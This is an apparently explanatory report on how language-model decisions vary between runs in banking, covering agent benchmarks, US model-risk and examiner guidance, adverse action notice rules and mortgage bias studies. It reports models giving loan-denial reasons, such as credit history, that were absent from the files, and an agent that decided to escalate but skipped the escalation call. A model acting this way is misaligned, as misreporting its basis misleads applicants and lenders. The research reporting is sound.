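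The low figures in the bottom row exaggerate the problem, because they count any change in free text, such as the reason an agent gives when it passes a case to a person. But some of these changes affect what evidence the agent finds. In all three runs of one case involving a data error, Sonnet used the same four tools in the same order and decided to escalate. In the first run, it searched for earlier fixes with a long term and found nothing. In the other two, it used a shorter term and found a record of 50 similar cases that people had resolved by escalating. An auditor who replayed this case would see the same decision and might not notice that it was based on different information.

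In an older, more worrying example from the same benchmark, Gemini 2.0 Flash decided to escalate a data error in all three runs but called the tool that hands the case to a person in only one. A log of decisions alone would not show this inconsistency.

Khatchadourian also tested how incomplete logs affect these scores. He took 48 recorded runs, in which decisions and steps agreed perfectly, and deleted the first tool call from every record. Agreement stayed perfect because every record had the same gap, and it stayed perfect when he deleted all the calls. A check for required tools detected the gap in only half the records, because the other half came from cases where tools were optional. Comparing each log with a second one, written as each tool finished, detected every deletion. A bank that uses agreement between logs as evidence therefore needs a separate check that the logs are complete.

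The benchmark also revealed a flaw in the older comparisons between small local models and Claude. The requests to Claude omitted the temperature setting, although the logs recorded it as zero, so Claude ran with its default sampling while the local models ran at temperature zero.

Agents using two locally run models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, checked whether internal and external financial records matched, repeating each case eight times. In all 99 cases with usable records, the decision, final text and every tool call were identical across runs. The task required the same four checks each time, so the agents had little room to vary.

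### Consistent but wrong

Qwen2.5-7B made the same decision every time on each of 50 transaction alerts, but its decisions matched the assigned labels only 38 percent of the time. The labels called for dismissing 25 of the 50 alerts, so a program that dismissed everything would have scored 50 percent. Claude Opus 4 made the same decision every time on only 72 percent of the alerts, but its decisions matched the labels 69 percent of the time. No independent expert has checked the labels, so these percentages are a rough guide to accuracy, but they suggest that consistency is a poor basis for choosing a model.

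Khatchadourian tested models against explicit rules, using 108 situations in which a banking assistant proposes an action and a second model must allow it, block it or send it for review. In one set, a referral offer had an end date, and the second model could allow a referral only if the date was known not to have passed. He gave each situation three times to each of two models. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash gave its most common verdict for a situation 93 percent of the time and followed the rules in 83 percent of its answers. Jev, a specialised model that only picks from a list of categories, gave its most common verdict 99 percent of the time but followed the rules in 55 percent of its answers.

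Jev gave the same wrong verdict all three times in 46 situations, while DeepSeek did so in 9. Jev never allowed a forbidden action, but it allowed a third of the actions for which required evidence was missing, and it blocked 40 of the 107 requests it should have allowed. Anyone choosing between the two on consistency would have picked Jev. If a customer asked the bank to rerun a wrongly refused request, it would almost certainly be refused again.

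### What vague instructions add

Vague instructions create more near-ties between possible answers, although vagueness alone does not make the answers to identical requests vary. These near-ties probably explain why answers to document questions varied most in Khatchadourian and Franco's study. A request to list Citigroup's main risk factors leaves open how many to include and in what order, whereas a query that adds up a column can be written in only a few sensible ways.

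Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026), in *From Regulation to Implementation*, asked five models to draft two documents that EU law requires: a digital battery passport, which records what a battery contains, and a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the privacy risks of a project. For each document, they wrote four prompts with different kinds of guidance and ran each prompt 20 times per model at a temperature of 0.7. Their consistency score, which has a maximum of 1, measures whether the same fields appear across runs and ignores differences in wording.

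Most scores on the battery passport were perfect. The main exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 0.77 on the medium prompt. Bücheler and colleagues interpret this as a change in the structure of its output in roughly one in four runs. But the score counts fields, so a single run that renamed many of them could lower it sharply, and the number of unusual runs may have been smaller.

Claude's drop also shows that more guidance does not always make output more consistent. Claude scored 1.00 when the prompt supplied only the text of the regulation. It scored 0.96 with the medium prompt, which listed the required data, gave rules for extracting it, and named the official template without reproducing it. When the prompt included the full template, the score returned to 1.00. A plausible explanation is that with the medium prompt, Claude knew what to include but had to invent the arrangement.

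The privacy assessment has no official format, and there the models varied much more:

| Prompt for the privacy assessment | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | Ministral 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the sections | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Text of the law | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Plain summary of the law's four requirements | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
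| The four requirements split into 21 items | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Replacing the law's text with a list of 21 items removed more than half of the inconsistency for Claude, GPT-4o and Ministral. Quoting the law was little better than letting the model choose its own sections. A lender could expect similar inconsistency if it pasted a broad legal standard into a prompt and asked whether an applicant was creditworthy. An instruction to refer every applicant whose debt payments exceed 40 percent of income would leave the model much less to decide. Bücheler and colleagues used only one temperature, so their results do not show how much of the remaining variation came from random sampling.

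The table is further evidence against the size explanation. Ministral, Llama and Qwen all have between 7 and 8 billion weights, yet with the law's text as the prompt they scored 0.49, 0.81 and 0.92. Ministral was no more consistent than GPT-4o, but it included more of the legally required content than Qwen, the most consistent model.

More detailed instructions led to fewer correctly formatted battery passports. With the regulation's text alone, 98 percent of the files followed the technical format that other companies' software needs to read them. With the longest prompt, which contained the full template, only 5 percent did, although all four models with a consistency score for that prompt included the same fields in every run. A compliance team that lengthens a prompt to make the output more consistent therefore has to check that other software can still read the files.

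## How bank supervisors treat models whose answers vary

If a bank reruns its own cases and finds, for example, a disagreement rate of 10 percent on suspicious-transaction alerts, it has no official limit to compare that rate with, because the federal agencies that supervise American banks have not set one. Their current guidance on models, from April 2026, does not cover generative AI. A framework that one of the agencies wrote for its examiners in November 2026 contains no enforceable standards, but it acknowledges that these systems' answers vary and gives banks some idea of what an examiner might ask.

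### The guidance of 2011

For fifteen years, SR 11-7 was the main American guidance on model risk management, which covers how a bank tests, documents and monitors the quantitative models it relies on. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it together in April 2011. The OCC's *Bulletin 2011-12* (2011), which announced the same guidance, told banks to evaluate a model's conceptual soundness, monitor it in use and analyse its outcomes. For a credit score, that means checking that the design makes sense, watching whether the score still works as the economy changes, and comparing predicted defaults with actual ones. Banks also needed what the Federal Reserve called "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective, informed people with enough influence to get a model changed.

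SR 11-7 called for documentation detailed enough that someone unfamiliar with a model could understand how it works, what it assumes and where it fails. It did not require a model to return identical outputs for identical inputs. Its closest recommendation was to check whether small changes in the inputs cause unexpectedly large changes in the output, which can be a sign of an unstable model. A lender using a language model could run that check by rewording an applicant's letter, but the check would not show whether the model gives different answers to the same letter.

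In 2011 few banks had reason to run the same case through a model twice. A typical credit score comes from a formula, so the same figures always give the same score. Some bank models did use random draws, for example to simulate losses on a portfolio, but they averaged many thousands of draws, and the average barely changed between runs. A language model that decides on a loan usually runs only once, so the variation in its answers isn't averaged out.

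Outcomes analysis can miss this kind of inconsistency. Suppose 1,000 applicants each have a 5 percent chance of defaulting, and a model approves each of them with a probability of one half. It approves about 500 people, of whom about 25 default. A second run would approve a different group of about 500, again with about 25 defaults. The default rate would match the bank's prediction both times, even though about half of the applicants would have received a different decision in the second run.

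The 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, was formally non-binding, but banks had reason to treat it as more than advice. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, notes that SR 11-7 contained no statement that it was unenforceable and tied several of its provisions to "supervisory expectations". The 2011 guidance was also detailed, calling for a review of every model at least once a year and board approval of the bank's policies.

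According to the American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That finding did not make SR 11-7 binding on banks, because the Act requires agencies to submit rules to Congress and defines "rule" broadly enough to include some guidance.

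### What the 2026 guidance leaves out

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2 and the OCC announced as Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) also supersedes a 2021 statement on models that banks use to combat money laundering.

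The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) narrows the definition of a model. The 2011 definition covered any quantitative method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The new one covers only "complex" quantitative methods and removes mathematical theories from the list. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as a sum in a spreadsheet, and deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Generative AI and agentic AI (systems that act in several steps) are also outside the document's scope, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving".

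The guidance therefore excludes some of the most repeatable systems a bank owns and some of the least repeatable:

| System at a lender | Same result for the same input? | Covered by the 2026 guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| A rule, with no statistical analysis behind it, that refers applicants whose debt payments exceed 40 percent of income | Yes | No |
| A credit score based on a complex statistical formula | Yes | Yes |
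| A machine-learning model that predicts defaults from payment records | Usually | Yes |
| A language model that recommends approving or declining | Often not | No |

Whether the guidance covers a system does not depend on whether its answers are repeatable. A deterministic credit score counts as a model because it is based on a statistical theory. The guidance would still exclude a language model even if the bank ran it on a batch-invariant server and got the same answer every time. The exclusion neither bans systems whose answers vary nor gives them permission to vary.

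Many banks will combine systems from different rows of the table. Suppose a language model reads an applicant's payslips and passes the monthly income to a conventional credit-scoring formula. On one run it includes a bonus and reports $4,700, and on the next it leaves the bonus out and reports $4,200. The score changes, even though the formula always gives the same result for the same inputs. A bank that validated only the formula, which is the part the guidance covers, could find nothing wrong and miss the source of the inconsistency.

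For the models it does cover, the guidance is much less demanding than SR 11-7. It sets no timetable for validation, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. How closely a bank should oversee a model depends on the model's materiality, which combines its purpose with how much business decisions rely on its output. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

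The section on models from outside suppliers is also less demanding. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were expected to obtain the supplier's evidence of how it developed a model, validate the model independently, and have a plan in case the supplier stopped providing it. Sullivan & Cromwell note that the new text allows for the possibility that a supplier's trade secrets may limit what a bank can see, and no longer explicitly calls for such a plan. None of this applies directly to a rented language model, but taking the lighter approach to one would be risky. A bank without a plan would have to move its credit decisions to a different model in a hurry when the provider retired the one it was using.

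### What still applies to a language model

Banks that use generative AI still have to manage its risks. As Sullivan & Cromwell explain, the guidance recommends that a bank use its broader risk management and governance practices to decide what controls an excluded system needs. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but they add in a footnote that they may still act over violations of law, or over unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The footnote concerns the models that the guidance covers, but the duty to operate safely and soundly applies to everything a bank does, including its use of language models.

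The opinion article in American Banker supports the decision not to force language models into a framework that did not suit them, but criticises the agencies for not replacing it. It predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors generative AI, and who challenges the results. The criticism is fair with regard to general discipline, since SR 11-7 at least called for independent review of a bank's system. Banks lost less guidance on variation between runs, because the old validation methods did not test for it.

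In the April bulletin, the agencies said they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In May, *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), from Goodwin, another law firm, still described the OCC's guidance on governing AI as forthcoming. *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents*, an article from the software vendor CIMCON, says the agencies had published no timeline for the request and advises banks to build their own framework rather than wait. The vendor has a commercial interest in that advice, but it seems sound, because a bank already using a language model cannot put off controlling it until a consultation ends.

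In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC raised the bar for criticising banks, adopting standards meant to focus examiners on material financial risks instead of "process and documentation concerns", according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. This could weaken supervision of inconsistent models in particular. Problems with these models usually show up as missing records, untested settings and customers who receive different answers, and an examiner may struggle to show that any of these threatens a large bank's finances.

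### A framework for examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC went further on its own with Bulletin 2026-54. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) presents the bulletin as support for examiners evaluating how banks use "super intelligence" in their normal business. The term includes ordinary AI tools, such as a chatbot that answers questions about overdrafts. In a footnote, the OCC cites an executive order from the autumn of 2026 and explains that the term covers the technologies that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

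The framework fills part of the gap that the April guidance left. According to another footnote, the principles in Bulletin 2026-13 apply to systems that are neither generative nor agentic, and the new framework is more applicable to generative and agentic ones. The framework covers uses such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. The OCC used AI to help prepare the document, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

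The OCC's framework for examiners has even less force than the April guidance. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that it is a resource for examiners and does not set supervisory expectations for banks. The OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess their own systems. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and a bank doesn't have to define how much AI risk it is willing to take. If a language model gives inconsistent credit decisions, the bank should treat this as a credit, compliance or operational risk within its existing risk management framework.

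The OCC divides the subject into sixteen components and groups them under six "pillars". Two of the components, human review and cybersecurity, appear under two pillars each.

| Pillar | What it concerns | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
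| Control | Preventing unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Human review or monitoring; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance and accountability; human review or monitoring; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Detecting failures, containing them and recovering | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
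| Assurance | Evidence that the controls keep working | Testing; documentation and auditability; suppliers and other third parties; internal audit and independent challenge |

The common principle is that the possible consequences of a failure should determine how strict the controls are. A bank may classify a system by what could go wrong, how much authority the system has and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The agent may need tighter controls even though it normally does the same thing every time, because a mistake in its rule would make it send the wrong payment every time.

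The law firm Morrison Foerster lists further factors in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), including whether a decision can be reversed, how it affects customers and whether anyone can explain it. Reversibility is especially useful for judging inconsistency. If an agent sometimes escalates a suspicious-transaction alert and sometimes only marks it for investigation, someone will look at the case either way. If another agent sometimes escalates the alert and sometimes dismisses it, the bank may never look at the case again. The two agents could have the same disagreement rate, but the second needs much stricter control.

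The framework's opening paragraph also presents consistency as a reason to adopt AI. The OCC writes that the technology can help banks serve customers "faster and more consistently". AI may be more consistent than a large staff of loan officers, each with their own habits, but an examiner should not take this for granted. Even the recent models in Khatchadourian's benchmark sometimes gave the same case different decisions.

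### Variation that a bank expects

The framework mentions variable output most directly under model risk management. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, some established principles of model risk management may still help banks develop, validate and monitor these systems. But a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of that work based on the consequences of the use, the rate of change, the system's "non-determinism" and its reliance on outside or continuously updated models.

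This wording implies that banks can plan around nondeterminism, since there would be little reason to adapt validation to it if they had to eliminate it first. It doesn't specify whether adapting means testing more or less. One bank might conclude that a variable system needs more frequent tests, with every case repeated several times. Another might argue that comparing each output with a single expected answer no longer suits its system, and therefore test less. The first reading fits the framework's emphasis on consequences much better, at least for credit decisions.

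According to the same summary, a bank monitoring a system's performance may adjust its measurements, alarm thresholds and reporting to the system's "expected variability". To know how much variation to expect, the bank has to measure the disagreement rate before it puts the system into use.

A lender might keep 500 past applications as a test set and run each one twice a month. If the usual disagreement rate is 2 percent, about 10 of the 500 pairs will disagree. That number will vary by chance, but it should stay between 4 and 16 in about 95 percent of months. A month with 14 disagreements would therefore be no cause for concern, while 25 would be a strong sign that something had changed, perhaps the provider's serving software or the lender's own prompt. Without a baseline, the lender could not tell which result to investigate.

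A stable disagreement rate doesn't prove that the system is unchanged, since a new version could be just as consistent but reach different decisions. The lender should therefore also compare each month's decisions with those of earlier months to see whether the model now declines files it used to approve.

Monitoring may also need to cover average performance and "low-frequency events that could cause material harm". Testing before deployment can easily miss rare failures in a system whose answers vary. If a model makes a serious mistake once in every 1,000 runs, a test of 500 runs has a 61 percent chance of missing it. A bank that uses the model on 50,000 applications a year could then expect about 50 such mistakes a year. Morrison Foerster mentions "real time observability", which means watching a system while it works. For a lender, that could mean a separate program that stops any refusal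 whose stated reason contradicts the applicant's file.

The framework suggests that the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. It places documentation and auditability under assurance, next to testing, so records count as evidence that the controls work as well as a history of events. Under data governance, a bank may also consider how it retains the new data that a system creates, including prompts, outputs and logs, which provide much of the information needed to reconstruct what the system did.

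An examiner can ask a bank for its disagreement rate, and the bank would be wise to have one. But the repeated "may" in these summaries means the framework itself gives the examiner no basis for requiring one.

### State examiners and regulators abroad

The OCC supervises only some American banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks. In September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents those agencies, published a guide with questions that examiners may ask about AI, documents they may request and tiers for grading risk. This guide may matter more to many smaller banks than anything from the federal agencies. Most American banks have far less than $30 billion in assets, so the April guidance was not mainly for them, and a list of documents is easier to prepare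 for than a set of general principles. A bank that keeps no record of its prompts and model versions would struggle to answer even basic requests.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models in Finance*, Bagattini, Brière and colleagues summarise a workshop that the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets supervisor, held in June 2024 with the Alan Turing Institute in London and the Institut Louis Bachelier in Paris. They write that regulation and concern for reputation may limit financial firms' use of AI systems that fail to deliver outputs "predictably, consistently, and without significant risk of error". They also list "inconsistent or incorrect financial insights" among the possible harms to service quality. The report has no legal force, and its views are those of its authors, not ESMA.

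A survey at the same workshop shows why a demand for identical outputs would have been hard to meet. About 85 percent of the 32 respondents worked for organisations that already used language models. Almost half of those organisations relied on closed models from outside suppliers and so could not have changed how the suppliers' servers add up numbers. The sample was small and consisted of people interested in the subject, so the share among financial firms in general may have been quite different.

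The Singapore regulator's proposal on replicable AI development has the strongest wording on reproducibility, but even that wording would require only documentation. A firm could describe its model, data and settings well enough for someone else to rebuild the system, and the rebuilt system could still give a different answer on a borderline case.

### What a bank can defend

None of these supervisors' statements requires a bank to produce identical outputs. For generative AI, the American texts suggest that a bank should set its own limits on variation, based on the consequences, and keep records that let someone else check the result. Singapore's proposal puts more weight on the records. Not requiring identical outputs is sensible, because a strict rule would shut banks out of the strongest rented models without making any decision more accurate.

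The weakness of this position is that a bank can set its own limit very generously. Suppose a lender finds that its model gives different answers across repeated runs for 8 percent of applications, sets 10 percent as the expected level and reports every month that the system is within bounds. The lender would have measurements, a threshold and complete records, but those 8 percent of applicants would still receive a decision that depended on the run. An examiner following the framework could question whether 10 percent is reasonable for such an important decision, but would have no official figure to compare it with.

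A better justification would start from the applications that get different answers on different runs. The lender could run every application three times and send those with mixed results to an employee. If the model has a 0.9 probability of approving a particular file on each run, three runs give mixed results 27 percent of the time, so the check would miss most files like it. At a probability of 0.5, it would catch 75 percent. Checking this way triples the number of requests and takes up the employee's time, which a bank could reasonably accept for mortgages and reject for sorting internal email.

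Another reason for supervisors to be relaxed about inconsistency is that it often costs the bank nothing. In the example of the 1,000 applicants, the lender earns the same interest and suffers the same defaults whichever 500 people it approves. Model risk management exists mainly to protect banks from losses and bad decisions, and by that standard the lender has done well. The refused applicants have to rely on lending law, which, as Morrison Foerster note, applies to a bank in the same way whether or not it uses AI.

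## A credit decision made by a language model

In the US, applicants' main protection is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements through Regulation B. Suppose someone applies for a $15,000 car loan. The applicant spends 38 percent of their income on debt payments, started their current job eight months ago, and made one late credit card payment last year. The lender's language model refuses the loan and gives the short time in the job as the reason. If the lender runs the same file again, the model might refuse because of the debt payments instead, or approve the loan.

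### What the lender owes the applicant

The Act bans discrimination in lending on grounds that include race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance, according to PolicyRisk's *CFPB Tweaks Credit Rules to Fight Hidden Lender Biases*. The Act also requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses credit, it must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. Lawyers call this statement an adverse action notice.

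Under the official commentary on Regulation B, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must be the principal ones and must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" would be enough in the car loan example. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, points out that citing the lender's internal policies or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score would not be enough. "Our AI system did not recommend approval" would presumably be inadequate for the same reason.

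According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), the notice has two purposes. Having to explain a decision makes a lender less likely to discriminate, and knowing the reasons helps an applicant correct an error or improve the next application. Both purposes depend on the stated reasons being the real ones.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

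In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars stating that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It withdrew both in 2025, the 2022 circular on May 12, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said it would not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime, according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. As Shanklin and colleagues note, the circulars only clarified a duty that comes from the statute and the regulation, and that duty has not changed. A lender that uses a language model still has to send accurate notices.

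The law on discrimination changed more. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. Regulation B had recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test", since 1977. In April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that removes the effects test from July 21, 2026 but keeps the ban on disparate treatment. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

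Disparate impact may still matter in court. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, considers it unclear whether judges will accept the bureau's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, though not car loans, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it in 2015.

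### Why chance is not discrimination

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains no general ban on arbitrary decisions. If a model approves a borderline file in half of its runs, and the odds are the same whatever the applicant's race or sex, a refused applicant has had bad luck. The lender has not treated that person worse on a prohibited ground. (Whether such a decision is unfair in principle is the subject of the next section.)

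Random variation in a model's decisions makes discrimination harder to detect. Suppose a model approves a particular file 60 percent of the time when the applicant appears to be White and 50 percent of the time when the applicant appears to be Black. If a tester submits each version once, only the White version will be approved in 30 percent of such tests, and only the Black version in 20 percent, even though the model is biased against Black applicants. A single pair of applications therefore proves little.

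To separate bias from noise, a tester has to submit many pairs and count how often each version does better. Noise alone should split the disagreements about evenly. In this example, 100 pairs would typically produce a split of 30 to 20, which could easily be chance. With 400 pairs the split would be about 120 to 80, which would be strong evidence of bias.

### Bias in mortgage decisions

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, made this comparison with 8,373 real mortgage applications from 2023, all denied by the original lenders. They gave four small language models two versions of each application, with the applicant's finances identical in both. One version gave the income level and minority share of the actual neighbourhood, where most residents were Black or Hispanic, or at least 30 percent were Asian. The other gave the figures for a mostly White neighbourhood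 in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level.

Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version clearly more often. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, denying 54.7 percent of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 34.0 percent of the same applications when the neighbourhood was White. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap. Each model ran once per version at temperature zero, so the experiment did not measure variation between runs, but its gaps are too consistently one-sided for noise to explain. For Llama-3.1-8B, they were statistically significant in every combination of state and ethnic group.

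The size of the bias could be quite different in a real lender's system. The prompts stated the neighbourhood's minority share, which a careful lender would leave out, and omitted credit scores and savings, so the models had little other information to use. Telling the models to be fair did not reliably reduce the bias. An instruction to ignore neighbourhood characteristics cut Llama's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but a general instruction to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act raised Qwen2.5-7B's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

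In earlier experiments, researchers stated the applicant's race directly. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Bowen and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 6,000 applications based on 1,000 real records and found racial disparities, while Cook and Kazinnik found differences larger than those in historical lending.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

Agarwal and colleagues also examined the reasons the models gave. When Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model adapted for finance, denied both versions of an application from a Black neighbourhood in Georgia, it cited credit history in 52.6 percent of the original versions and 45.9 percent of the White-neighbourhood versions, although the prompts contained no credit history. A lender that copied this reason into a notice would name a factor nobody had considered. Running the model at temperature zero would only make it repeat the error.

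Mistral-7B, the model with almost no gap in its decisions, often gave "Other" as its reason for denial. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave this reason for 51.3 percent of the original versions and 7.7 percent of the others. An unexplained "Other" gives the applicant nothing to correct or dispute, and it probably doesn't meet Regulation B's requirement for specific reasons.

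Variation between runs also makes a refusal hard to explain. Suppose the model refuses the car loan in half of its runs. Some refusals cite the eight months in the job and others cite the debt payments. Both facts are in the file, so either reason looks plausible, but both were also in the file when the model approved the loan. A random draw or a rounding difference separated the refusals from the approvals, and no notice lists that as a reason.

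A lender could argue that the notice needs to name only the factors that counted against the applicant, and that short employment was one of them. That argument is reasonable if short employment makes refusal more likely, which the lender can test. It could change the eight months of employment to five years, run the file 100 times and compare the results with 100 runs of the original. If refusals fell from 50 to 10, length of employment would be a well-supported reason. If they fell only to 47, there would be little support for the model's explanation.

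*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5 decided 32 invented financial cases, eight of them about credit, and gave its usual verdict in 959 of 960 runs. In the remaining run, it referred a clear credit approval to a person, citing a single delinquency in the file. One exception is too few to estimate a rate, but an employee who saw only this chance result would have had no reason to doubt it.

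The explanation for a refusal may also not match the decision if the lender updates its model between the two. Han trained a conventional scoring formula on real applications for home equity credit, then retrained it with more data. Each version always gave the same result for the same file, but the two versions gave different results for 23 of 1,937 applications. One applicant's risk score fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, just below the cutoff of 0.55, which changed a denial to a referral. If the lender used the new version to write that applicant's notice, it would be explaining a denial with a model that would have referred the application. A lender should therefore save the reasons when it makes the decision, along with the version that produced them.

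Even when a lender uses a fixed formula, people can disagree about which reasons for a decision are the principal ones. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed would assign 2 of the joint 4 points to each factor, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either late payments or inquiries would. The commentary allows lenders to choose among methods. A lender with a fixed formula can at least apply its chosen method the same way to everyone, whereas a language model may weigh the same file differently from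 one run to the next.

The commentary also distinguishes credit scoring systems, whose notices must name factors that were scored, from judgmental systems, whose notices must name factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". A language model fits neither description well. When a scoring system leaves an application undecided and an employee then refuses it, the notice must give reasons from both stages. A lender that sends files with mixed results to an employee would be wise to follow the same rule, and to record which factors counted against the applicant at each stage.

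### When variation falls unevenly

A model can treat two groups alike on average and still give one of them much less reliable decisions. Suppose 10 percent of one group and 30 percent of another are borderline, and the model approves each borderline applicant with probability one half. On average, two runs will disagree on half of the borderline applicants, which is 5 percent of the first group and 15 percent of the second.

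| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved on every run | 450 | 350 |
| Refused on every run | 450 | 350 |
| Borderline | 100 | 300 |
| Expected approvals in one run | 500 | 500 |
| Expected to get different decisions in two runs | 50 | 150 |

The disagreement rate is 5 percent in group A and 15 percent in group B, so members of group B are three times as likely to get a decision that depends on the run. An audit of approval rates would miss this difference because both groups are approved at the same rate. The difference could easily arise if people in group B tended to have shorter credit histories, which would give the model less to base a decision on.

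American law probably offers group B no remedy. The lender does not intend the difference, so a claim of disparate treatment would probably fail. A claim of disparate impact would fit better, but the CFPB no longer recognises such claims under Regulation B. Such claims also usually concern a lower approval rate, and here the rates are equal, so a court would have to accept that an unreliable decision is a harm in itself.

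Researchers studied this problem before lenders had language models. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained many versions of conventional classifiers, programs that sort people into categories, on different random samples of the same data. They then measured how often two versions agreed about a person, which they call self-consistency. Each version always gave the same answer to the same input, so the variation came from training and not from repeated runs.

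In COMPAS, a widely used dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, nearly a quarter of the people had a self-consistency of about 0.5, so their classification was close to a coin toss. About half were below 0.7. The levels were almost identical across racial groups. In an older census dataset used to predict income, classifications were noticeably more arbitrary for men than for women. Cooper and colleagues rarely found such differences between groups in other datasets. In New York mortgage data from 2017, their method set aside roughly equal shares of Hispanic and non-Hispanic applicants as too uncertain to classify.

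They also found that much of the apparent unfairness between groups came from relying on a single trained version of a model. When they combined the votes of 101 versions and declined to classify people on whom the versions disagreed too often, most differences in error rates between groups became small. These results show that a lender has to measure uneven variation between groups separately from error rates, though they don't show how often it occurs in language models.

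Sending uncertain cases to employees could also create an unequal burden. In the example, group B would face three times as many manual reviews, with the delays and document requests they involve. That is probably still better than a random refusal.

### Tests that repeat the same file

Han gave 32 of the real home equity applications to two small Llama models, five times each, without setting a temperature. The smaller model gave its most common decision for each application in 138 of 160 runs, a disagreement rate between 18 and 28 percent. The larger model did so in 142. At temperature zero, the smaller model repeated every decision and every word, but it approved all 32 applications, including 12 that the conventional formula had denied.

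The same small model behaved very differently when Han arranged it as a chain of agents that passed reports to one another. With fifty agents, the most common decision was denial for 30 of the 32 applications. Both arrangements were poor at telling applicants apart. For a lender, rearranging the agents would therefore be as serious a version change as replacing the model, even though the model's name and weights stayed the same.

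*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) most clearly separates bias from noise, using the related task of deciding what consumers should receive when they complain about financial firms. Two models rewrote each of 1,000 complaints in 36 styles suggesting different ages, places, levels of education and social status, with instructions to keep every fact. Three systems then decided whether the consumer should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

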